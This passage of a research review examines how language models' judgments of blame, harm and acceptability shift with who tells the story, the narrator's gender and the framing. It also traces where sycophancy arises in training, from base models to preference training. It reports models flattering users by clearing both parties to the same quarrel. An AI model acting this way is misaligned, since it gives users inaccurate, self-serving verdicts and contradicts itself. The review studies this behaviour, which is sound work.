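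*d* = (*p*(effort) + *p*(ability)) − (*p*(difficulty) + *p*(luck)),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to that reason. A positive *d* means that the model puts the outcome down to the person, and a negative one that it blames circumstances. The influence of the observer is the value of *d* without one minus the value with one.

This setting tests whether somebody else's explanation of a failure changes the model's, as a colleague's remark that Daniel was just unlucky might. Despite its name, it doesn't test the actor-observer asymmetry in the model, because the model is neither the person who failed nor the observer.

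Observers changed the models' explanations little when they cited effort or ability, and more when they cited difficulty or luck, especially if the text also gave the observer's race, religion or nationality. The direction of this effect is hard to establish. Raj and colleagues report that adding the observer's identity made the shifts more negative, and they read this as a greater role for circumstances, but by their own formula a negative shift means that the model put more weight on the person.

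The results are clearer for the models' explanations when there is no observer. In the Llama family, the 1-billion-parameter model tended to explain events by circumstances, while the 70-billion-parameter model tended to explain them by the person. A model's starting point affects how far a role prompt can shift it, as in GPT-5.1's 94 records.

Most of the failures in these statements hurt only the person who failed. Some of the medical ones harm somebody else, for example when a health worker overlooks an allergy and the patient has complications. But the model has to explain why the failure happened, not judge how bad it was, and the researchers don't compare failures that injure someone with failures that don't.

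Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, tested how models respond when the grammatical person of a question changes. They collected 345 dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, where a decision may lead to the loss of lives or large sums of money. Each dilemma came with descriptions of a "Character A" who holds particular values. In a dilemma about a scarce kidney, for example, the character might put fairness ahead of the chance of survival. The model had to judge whether this character would find a given action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

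The standard questions were in the third person. When the researchers asked them in the first person, accuracy fell significantly. Most of the models' answers also became harder to steer. The researchers measured steering as how far a description moves a model towards a value, as a share of the furthest it could move. If a model prefers self-esteem to safety 60% of the time, and a description of a safety-minded character brings that down to 20%, the model has moved 40 of a possible 60 percentage points, or about 67%.

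First-person questions made models easier to steer towards safety when safety conflicted with self-esteem. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because developers stress safety in training, so the first person brings out a preference the model already has, but they didn't test this explanation.

The first-person prompt worsened the model's grasp of the character's values, so it did not simply make the model a better actor. A model told to be Daniel may therefore be mixing Daniel's interests with preferences from its own training. The comparison is loose, though, because Character A is judging a dilemma and has no act of their own to excuse, whereas the narrator and the opponent are both defending themselves. The stakes in these dilemmas also include serious harm, but the model doesn't rate the harm or anyone's blame for it.

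The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark did not let models answer "it could be either", though that would often have been the honest answer. Adding that option might not have kept them from taking sides. In the *CLASH* dilemmas, the right answer was "ambiguous" when a character valued both sides equally. GPT-5 gave that answer 24% of the time, DeepSeek-3.1 12%, and the best of the 14 models 63%. Two people who tried a sample of the dilemmas gave it 96% of the time.

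## Whether the harm itself is rated worse from the victim's side

In the experiments described so far, models judged who was at fault, why a task had failed or whether an action was acceptable. Research on the magnitude gap in people measures how bad they think the harm was. None of the studies covered here had a model rate the severity of the same harm as told by the victim, the perpetrator and somebody neutral, so they can't show whether language models have a magnitude gap.

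A model could pass every test for bias in blame and still rate the harm itself differently for each side. It might tell both Ruth and Daniel that he had been careless, but tell her that she had lost something irreplaceable and him that it was only a mug. Ruth would then expect more than a muttered apology, and Daniel would think his apology was enough.

Some experiments have tested closely related questions. Models rated a distressing situation described in the first and the third person, a victim's character, or the suffering of people who differed only in gender.

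### Living through a bad situation and watching one

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) studies appraisals, the evaluations people make of a situation, such as how unpleasant or unfair it is. The researchers assembled 270 everyday scenarios, about 18 for each of 15 emotions, and asked 17 questions about each on a scale from 1 to 11. In the standard version, models were told to imagine that the scenario had recently happened to them and that they had felt the emotion in question. In the third-person version, they were told to consider somebody else in the same situation. Eight models answered both versions. The 72 human participants answered only the standard version, so the study did not measure how changing the viewpoint affects people's ratings.

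For each model, the researchers compared the two sets of ratings for every combination of emotion and question, 255 in all. They measured the difference with Cliff's δ,

δ = P(first > third) − P(first < third),

where "first" and "third" are ratings drawn at random from the first-person and third-person versions. It is 0 if neither version tends to get higher ratings and 1 if every first-person rating is higher than every third-person one. In the table, a positive number always means that the situation seemed worse or harder in the first person.

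| Model | Significant changes out of 255 | More unpleasant | More unfair | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 38 | Contempt 0.53, anger 0.32 | Boredom 0.56, contempt 0.51, guilt 0.44 | Seven emotions, 0.49 to 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | Contempt 0.64 | None | Four emotions, 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | None | None | Three emotions, 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 | None | None | Contempt 0.91 |
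| GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ 32B, o4-mini | 0 | None | None | None |

Wherever these three kinds of rating changed, the situation was rated worse from the victim's side. Other ratings were less regular. Phi-4 rated its understanding of a situation lower when it happened to somebody else, whereas Muse Glimmer rated its understanding higher. The researchers see the contrast between the two perspectives as a sign that models systematically soften other people's bad experiences. But unpleasantness ratings changed in only two of the eight models and unfairness ratings in only one, so it is more accurate to say that some models sometimes do this. Being recent doesn't explain which ones do, since Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.6 Luna both date from 2026.

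Cliff's δ also doesn't measure how many points a rating moved. If a model rated the pleasantness of every contempt scenario 2 in the first person and 3 in the third, δ would reach its maximum size even though the ratings moved by only one point. This could easily happen here, because the models rated different scenarios for the same emotion much more alike than people did.

However, each comparison used only about 18 scenarios, so the tests could have missed smaller shifts. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Gemini 2.5 Flash changed significantly for any single emotion, but when the researchers pooled all the emotions, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings changed on four of the 17 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on three. Only o4-mini showed no change either for single emotions or in the pooled ratings.

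Even a clear result would cover only half of the role gap, because nobody in the comparison speaks as the perpetrator. Someone to whom something bad has happened is roughly a victim, and a third-person description is roughly a neutral account, so the comparison resembles the victim part, S_V − S_N.

The scenarios about guilt are the closest to a perpetrator's view, since people usually feel guilty about something they have done. In these scenarios, DeepSeek R1 held other people more responsible for the situation when it imagined feeling guilty itself than when it considered a guilty stranger (δ = 0.67). This resembles the actor-observer asymmetry, but it is one result from one model, and it concerns responsibility rather than the severity of the harm.

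### Thinking better of the victim

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* measured how much a harm raises a model's opinion of the person harmed, using a story much like the one about the mug. Ariana borrows her classmate Lucia's iPad and returns it in one version but breaks it in the other. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, ten times for each version.

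Lucia behaves the same in both versions, but every model rated her more favorably when her iPad broke. Her average rating rose by 0.5 points with DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 with ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 with ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rise was 0.5 in the human experiment used as the benchmark. Psychologists call this the virtuous victim effect, and one explanation is that thinking well of victims motivates people to help them and to punish whoever hurt them.

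Ratings of Lucia's character don't measure how bad a model thinks her loss is, and one of the two versions has no loss to rate. A model could consider a broken iPad trivial, rating it 2 out of 9 whether Lucia or Ariana told the story, and still rate Lucia's character 1.9 points higher. It could also rate the breakage much worse after Lucia's account than after Ariana's without changing its opinion of her. To detect a difference between the two sides, a study would need an account of the same breakage from each side and a question about how bad the breakage was.

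Human ratings show the same pattern for a more serious harm. In a story about a sexual assault, people rated the victim 1.1 points higher than a woman to whom nothing had happened. When the victim had first agreed to intimacy and then asked the man to stop, people rated her only 0.2 points higher. He assaulted her in both cases, so the difference comes from something other than the harm, probably that people partly blamed her.

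The models' ratings can't show whether character and severity are connected, because few models gave usable answers about the assault. When the story included no prior consent, only the two ChatGPT models rated the victim. ChatGPT 5 Thinking gave her 9.0, up from 8.2 for the woman in the harmless version. ChatGPT 5 Instant had already given that woman 9.0, the top of the scale. When the story included prior consent, ChatGPT 5 Thinking again gave the victim 9.0, so it didn't penalise her as people had, but a rating at the maximum couldn't show much of a difference.

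Models also talk about victims far more than people do. For *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 ambiguous situations from online forums, such as a remark that women take a long time to shop. They asked 104 people and four models whether each situation was sexist and why, then recorded whose perspective each answer considered. An answer took the victim's perspective if it discussed the outcome for the victim, and the perpetrator's if it discussed the perpetrator's intentions, behaviour or background.

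| | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's perspective | 15% | 26% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Perpetrator's perspective | 28% | 35% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Answered "sexist" | 53% | 36% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Answered "not sexist" | 38% | 49% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Answered "it depends" | 6% | 11% | 32% | 22% | 26% |

People mentioned the perpetrator's side about twice as often as the victim's. GPT-3.5 and the two later models mentioned the victim's side more often, in more than four answers out of five. But these answers didn't necessarily side with the victim, since an answer could discuss the victim and conclude that nobody had been hurt. GPT-3.5 called almost the same share of situations sexist as people did, and differed mainly in saying "it depends" where people said "not sexist".

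Part of the difference may come from length, since the models could write several paragraphs while some people answered in a few words, and a longer answer has room for more perspectives. The models date from 2020 to 2024, so the exact percentages are of historical interest. Still, a chatbot that mentions the effect on the victim in nearly every answer may seem to rate the harm as severe when it has only learned to write thoroughly.

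### When the accused is called the victim

The word "victim" can also work in favour of the person accused. Defenders of an accused man sometimes call him the real victim, for example of a false allegation. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on how people respond. In these, 2,941 Americans read invented news reports about an alleged sexual or physical assault, or about a police officer who had shot an unarmed civilian. One group read a report that called the accuser or the civilian the victim, another read one that called the accused or the officer the victim, and a third read one that called nobody the victim.

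Readers tended to support whoever was called the victim, including when a man accused of assault described himself that way, when a woman was accused of assaulting a man, and even in the shooting, where nobody disputed the facts. The effect was reliable only among participants who copied out a passage containing the victim language when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. The researchers think these readers assumed the writer had chosen the word for a reason, while others missed the hint or gave more weight to the facts. But participants chose their passages after giving their ratings, so those persuaded by the label may simply have been more likely to cite it.

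The victim label can also reduce support for the person it describes. In an earlier study of the allegations against the American judge Brett Kavanaugh, readers who didn't cite the label supported him less when the report called him a victim. These readers were more liberal than most of the other participants.

In the assault experiments, the support score averaged four ratings: empathy for the person, how believable they were, how much harm they had suffered, and how responsible they were (reverse-scored). The accused could therefore score higher because readers believed him or sympathized with him more, even if they didn't think he had suffered more harm. For the police shooting, the researchers replaced the harm question with one about emotional suffering, because it was obvious who had been shot.

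The same design would also work for testing a language model. The version without the label would be the neutral account, and separate questions about harm and responsibility would distinguish severity from blame. This would be a cleaner test than adding a sentence about past behaviour to an AITA post, because the label adds no new evidence. The human result is also a reason to keep the word "victim" out of neutral accounts.

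### The victim's gender

The closest thing to a severity rating in these studies comes from a study of gender, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o rewrote 11,270 AITA posts about conflicts between two people, producing four versions of each that differed only in whether the poster and the other person were men or women. GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-32B and a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers then judged whether the poster was at fault.

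All four models were more lenient when the poster was a woman. The odds of blame (the probability that the model blames the poster divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 9% to 52% lower than for a man. The other person's gender mattered more. When that person was a woman instead of a man, the odds of blaming the poster were 2.7 (Qwen-32B) to 9.2 (GPT-5 mini) times as high.

Most posts are clear enough that even a ninefold change in the odds doesn't alter the verdict, so changing one party's gender flipped only 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of the flips were noise, but 64% to 73% of them favoured the woman. In romantic conflicts, changing one person's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex. Without those posts, a female counterparty still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4 in every model.

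For 15% of the posts, the models also rated the counterparty from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including how much harm or distress that person had experienced. For the same conflict, they rated the harm 0.29 to 0.47 points higher when the counterparty was a woman. The more this rating rose, the more likely the verdict was to change from NTA to YTA, and this link was significant in three of the four models.

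The difference in rated harm is real, but it isn't a role gap, because the poster told the story in every version and only the other person's identity changed. Women also received higher ratings for vulnerability, reasonableness and need of protection, and lower ratings for responsibility. The most consistent increase was in sympathy, at 0.42 to 0.50 points. Harm raised the models' opinion of Lucia, and a generally kinder view of the woman could similarly have shifted all of these ratings, including harm, without the model weighing her losses separately.

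Exchanging the two parties to test the effect of role can distort the result if it also exchanges their genders. Sharma and colleagues' two effects combine when a story changes from a woman describing her conduct towards a man to a man describing the same conduct towards a woman. By their coefficients, the odds of blaming the narrator are then about 3 times as high in Qwen-32B and 17 times as high in Llama 70B. Retelling a woman's AITA post from the man's side changes the genders in this way. If she was in the right, the model's bias helps it reach the correct pair of verdicts. If a man was in the right and the woman retells the story, the same bias could lead the model to blame him and clear her. Both verdicts would be wrong, but the pair would still count as consistent in the moral sycophancy score.

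A severity test is less exposed to the effects of gender because the injured person is the same in all three accounts, but the narrator still changes. If the victims in a set of stories are mostly women and the perpetrators mostly men, a gap between their accounts could come partly from the models' leniency towards female narrators. Running every story with all four combinations of victim and perpetrator gender would separate the effect of the narrator's gender from the effect of the narrator's side.

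### Is it worse to hurt a woman, or only less permissible?

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each question up to 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages.

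| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
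| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven models rated harming the woman significantly less acceptable in at least one of the two comparisons. The other three each gave the same answer every time, so they showed no gender gap, though they disagreed completely with one another about the dilemma. Models refused only questions about harming a woman. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. The averages leave out refusals, so they may understate the difference.

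The answers about torture suggest that these models do not think a woman suffers more than a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly agreed with torturing a woman to prevent the apocalypse but almost always rejected abusing her. Qwen3.6's ratings differed by about four points in the same direction. Torture is at least as severe as abuse, so it would be at least as hard to justify if the ratings followed the severity of the harm. Bolzoni and Capraro chose the two words because people associate abuse with violence against women, and that association explains the pattern better than any estimate of suffering.

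In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) had six decision models rate how acceptable it was to insult, harass, abuse or torture a man or a woman, either to prevent one of five disasters or for no stated reason. Decision models are language models that return a probability for each of a few fixed answers so that software can act on the most likely one. When the act would prevent a disaster, all six models rated every act as more acceptable against a man. When no reason was given, the gap for harassment, abuse and torture nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.02 to +0.22 points on a seven-point scale.

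If a model treated the same act as more harmful to a woman than to a man, it should arguably rate the act as worse with or without a disaster. The small gaps therefore suggest that the victim's gender mainly affects whether a model accepts harm for the sake of a greater good. But the gaps may also be small because torturing somebody for no reason is presumably rated near the bottom of the scale whoever the victim is, which leaves little room for a difference. Insults leave more room, and four of the six models rated insulting a woman as worse than insulting a man, by 0.39 to 0.75 points.

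## Where the asymmetry could come from in training

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about the mug and it agrees that Daniel was careless. Daniel then gives it his version, and it agrees that he did nothing wrong. At least three explanations fit these answers. The model may have learned from human writing how people talk in a quarrel, and continue in the voice of whoever is speaking (imitation). Its developers may have trained it, deliberately or not, to please its user. Or it may be weighing the evidence sensibly, since it hears only one person's account in each conversation (testimony).

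All three explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results when a researcher changes who the user is, what the model reads or how far its training has gone.

| Test | Imitation | Pleasing the user | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user passes on a first-person account by somebody else | Still favours the narrator | Stops favouring the narrator | Still favours the narrator |
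| The model reads both accounts, one marked as the user's | May favour the user | Favours the user | Favours neither |
| A base model judges the account | Favours the narrator | Doesn't favour the narrator | Favours the narrator, if it can weigh evidence at all |
| The model goes through preference training | Little change | Favours the user more | Little change |

Testimony can't be the whole explanation. In the Wikipedia quarrels, the model read the same transcript whichever speaker was labelled "Me", and the label still shifted the blame. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, GPT-4o read only the narrator's account but sided with the opponent when told to take the opponent's role. Imitation of human text could produce both results. People who label their own comments "Me" and then say whose behaviour was worse will usually name somebody else, and a model that has learned to continue such text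 would do the same even without a tendency to please users.

### Narrators and readers

A model can imitate either the person telling the story or the people replying to it. If a prompt tells it to play Daniel or write his side, the nearest human examples are the self-excusing accounts that Baumeister and his colleagues collected. GPT-4o seems to have imitated similar accounts in ELEPHANT, where some of the AITA posts it retold left out facts that counted against the new narrator.

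If the prompt asks for a verdict, the nearest training examples are readers' replies, which mostly favour the narrator. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 AITA posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and about 627,000 verdicts from the replies. In its development set, 54.4% of verdicts put the other party in the wrong, 29.8% blamed the narrator, 4.8% blamed everybody, 8.9% blamed nobody and 2.1% asked for more information. These percentages count individual replies, so posts with more replies weigh more, and they don't give the share of posts whose official verdict went against the narrator.

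One post shows how an account can win readers over. A man opened his door to an insurance salesperson, said "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson could speak, and shut the door. A friend called this rude. The man explained that he had saved himself and the salesperson time, and all seven readers whose verdicts the researchers counted judged the salesperson to be in the wrong.

Among the verdicts that blamed only one side, about 65% went in the author's favour. The authors may have been right that often, or may have left out what would have counted against them, so this doesn't prove that readers are biased. But a model could learn from such text that the usual reply to a first-person account of a quarrel is NTA. If it gave the more common answer when unsure, it would clear whichever party told the story. This could produce the double acquittals in ELEPHANT even in a model that nobody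 had trained to please.

The forum also has a smaller share of narrators at fault, about a third, compared with half in the retold pairs, by design. A model that applied the forum's rate to the pairs would find too few narrators at fault.

### What raters reward

The view that preference training teaches models to please rests largely on Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that the assistants praised a text more when users said they had written it or liked it. To see whether human raters encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices that Anthropic uses in preference training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and the researchers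 fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they don't differ, αᵢ is the feature's weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The largest weight for any single feature was about 0.24, which means that if two answers differed only in that feature, people would pick the one that had more of it 56% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

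The preference model used to train Claude 2 predicts which answer people would choose. When the researchers optimised answers against it, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Raters therefore reward agreement to some extent, but training on their preferences doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic.

In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues also measured social sycophancy in preference data, comparing the answers raters preferred with those they rejected for 1,445 advice requests from three datasets and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In the advice data, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, against 33% of rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, against 54%. In HH-RLHF, 5% of preferred answers validated the user, against 4% of rejected ones, and 47% were indirect, against 41%. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's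 framing.

These gaps are small, and the researchers did not check whether raters reward a model for clearing both parties of blame, which is the measure closest to the role gap. Ordinary preference data could hardly show this, because a rater who compares two replies to Ruth never sees what the model would tell Daniel. Each choice can look reasonable even when the choices together reward the model for contradicting itself.

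Agreement is also often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid before scoring how agreeable each answer was. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which collects choices from people in five countries). In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

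For invalid claims about morals and personal relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This category is the closest to Daniel's insistence that he did nothing wrong, and its margin in Chatbot Arena was the largest of the categories the researchers single out. Chatbot Arena voters had usually written the question themselves, which may explain why they liked being told they were right. The difference between the datasets suggests that the pressure to please depends heavily on which people developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

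Developers also use models as raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a model reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with scoring instructions that either stressed or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions stressed the values than when they played them down. Stressing randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment shows that an instruction to be supportive can have this effect, but not how often it does.

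### One witness

A judge who hears one witness has some reason to believe that witness, but not much, because people in the wrong also tell good stories. In an invented example, exactly one party to each quarrel is in the right, and both parties are equally likely to ask for a verdict. A party in the right gives a convincing account 90% of the time, and a party in the wrong 60% of the time. After a convincing account, the probability that the narrator is in the right is

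0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the only possible answers are YTA and NTA, the judge should say NTA. Both parties will give convincing accounts in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of quarrels, so this judge would clear both narrators in those quarrels without flattering either. ELEPHANT's 48% average is therefore compatible with a sensible reading of one-sided evidence.

A sensible judge who has heard only one side would be only 60% sure, and would ask what the other party might say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model talked with users about a conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and much less often prompted the user to consider that person's perspective. A model that ignores the absent party isn't weighing the user's account carefully. Asking a model for a probability instead of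 a verdict would show whether it is cautious or convinced.

A more direct test is to put both accounts into one prompt, as Christian and Mazor did. If the model still leans towards the account headed "My side", the lack of other evidence can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are imitation and a tendency to please the user. To tell these apart, a researcher has to separate the narrator from the user. In one version, Ruth is the user and writes "He broke my mug". In the other, the user writes "I found this post on a forum" and pastes in the same words. The account is identical, including its "I" and its omissions, but its narrator is no longer the user.

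Most researchers have rewritten the account in the third person. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a model turns an AITA post into a story about "Person A", keeps every material fact and ends by asking whether Person A acted wrongly. A second model then compares the answers to the two versions and counts them as different only if they assign fault differently for the act in question, ignoring sympathy, tone and length. This matters because the third-person rewrite in ELEPHANT changed the models' tone far more than their verdicts.

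Even a careful rewrite into the third person changes several things at once. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which studies models that answer surveys in place of people, found that third-person wording brought their answers closer to those of real respondents, and lists three possible reasons. The model may be less likely to treat the question as a test of itself, it may have no user to agree with, or it may switch from playing a character to predicting what people would say. The study doesn't establish which is right, and recommends directly varying the user's stated opinion or the instructions about the character. Retelling a quarrel in the third person also removes the narrator's voice, so a smaller gap between the victim's and perpetrator's versions would fit imitation as well as a tendency to please the user.

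Changing the form of the request gives weaker evidence. According to *SWAY* (2026), Shaikh and colleagues found that models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that using the first person increased the effect. A statement and a question can contain the same evidence, so testimony doesn't easily explain the difference.

Longer conversations are harder to interpret. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice on romantic relationships, models at first responded modestly differently to the original and reversed perspectives, and the gap widened in later turns. Moral sycophancy grew much less in Gemini 3 Flash than in GPT-5 Mini. The gap may widen because the user supplies more one-sided evidence, or because a model that learned to please users becomes less likely to disagree as the conversation continues. Testing follow-up messages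 that add no facts would separate these two explanations.

### Three models at every stage of training

All of these tests examine finished models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They used three model families whose developers have published a version of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model).

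Each checkpoint was tested on three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question and the user objects. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks a related question, and the score is how often the model takes the user's side. The ELEPHANT score averages four rates: how often the model validates the user in general advice, how often it is indirect in that advice, how often it validates AITA posters whom readers had blamed, and how often it accepts the framing of statements full of assumptions.

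| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
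| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

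The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. A model that ignored the user's views would score 50% on the opinion test, so the relevant measure is how far a score exceeds 50%. Tülu's excess was 34.8 points after instruction tuning and 42.0 after preference training, so 83% of the final excess was there before preference training began. That is still most of it, so the general conclusion holds.

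OLMo's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. Nobody rated those answers for agreeableness. Neither imitation of people nor human approval obviously explains the rise, and the researchers don't identify its cause.

The ELEPHANT average leaves out some of the results most relevant to interpersonal conflict. On AITA posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share of indirect answers by 18 percentage points in OLMo and about 16 in Tülu. It also made OLMo validate the poster more often (87.6%, up from 74.0%) but accept the poster's framing less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). Preference training changed these models' advice about conflicts more than the average suggests, but not always in the user's favor.

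The three base models accepted the poster's framing in 82% to 90% of their answers, compared with 65% for people. They validated the poster in 5% to 10% of answers, about the same as people (7%), and instruction tuning raised this to between 56% and 74%. Many of the base models' answers were incoherent, but in the coherent ones they validated the poster 14% to 20% of the time and accepted the framing even more often than they did overall. So the models seem to learn to accept a narrator's version of events in pre-training, as imitation predicts, and to comfort the narrator from their instruction-tuning examples.

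### Clearing both parties

The headline scores also leave out moral sycophancy, which Yang and colleagues report in an appendix. They asked each checkpoint to answer YTA or NTA for the 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and for the 1,591 retold pairs.

| Model | Checkpoint | Clears a blamed author | Gives no verdict on those posts | Clears both parties in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
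| SmolLM3 | Base | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 10.9% | 71.0% |
| | Preference-trained | 54.2% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| | Final | 65.6% | 17.2% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | Base | 99.7% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 88.4% | 0.1% | 81.1% |
| | Preference-trained | 90.6% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| | Final | 90.2% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Base | 80.0% | 0.6% | 76.3% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 95.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
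| | Preference-trained | 99.1% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| | Final | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

Preference training raised the rate of double acquittals by 6.5 points in OLMo and 1.9 in Tülu, and cut it by 24 in SmolLM3. Missing verdicts count as non-sycophantic, so they could explain some of SmolLM3's fall, but they don't explain most of it, at least on the single posts. On those posts, SmolLM3 cleared blamed authors in 92% of its actual verdicts after instruction tuning and 66% after preference training. Preference training did not create the problem in any of the three families, which agrees with the headline conclusion.

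These results are much weaker evidence of where the asymmetry began. SmolLM3's base model answered YTA to nearly everything and OLMo's answered NTA to nearly everything, and Yang and colleagues note that such answers reflect a preference for one label rather than a judgment of the story. A base model that had learned to imitate the forum should favour narrators and so lean towards NTA. OLMo and Llama did lean that way, but SmolLM3 leaned as far towards YTA. Because a label preference can produce either result, the test can't show whether base models favour narrators.

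The same caution applies to Tülu after training. It clears 99.4% of the authors whom readers blamed, and both parties in 99.7% of pairs, so its verdicts hardly depend on the story. It may be siding with every user, or it may have learned to answer NTA to this kind of question. Posts in the third person, or a prompt that reverses the labels so that one letter means "the narrator is at fault", would help distinguish these explanations. SmolLM3 is more informative because its answers vary, and its rate rose from almost zero to 71% with instruction tuning.

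### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues then asked which training data might be responsible. They ran the final model twice on each of 450 items from the opinion test, once with the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and once with the letter of the other answer. The model's activations at that letter differ slightly between the two runs. The average of the 450 differences is a direction in activation space, which the researchers treat as the model's internal direction for sycophancy.

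To test the direction, they added it to each model's activations while the model answered 20 new prompts that invited flattery or agreement with a mistake. Another model scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At the strongest setting, the average score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo. Random directions of the same size had little effect.

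They used the direction to score samples from the training data. For a training example *x*,

*s*(*x*) = (*a*(*x*) − μ) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the model's average activation while it reads the example, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than the average training text does.

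Instruction-tuning and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3 (0.025 for both). Preference data scored higher in OLMo (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu (0.001 against 0.014). But the models had seen 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference pairs in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo and 7 times as many in Tülu. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also instruction-tuning sets. The researchers take this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from instruction tuning.

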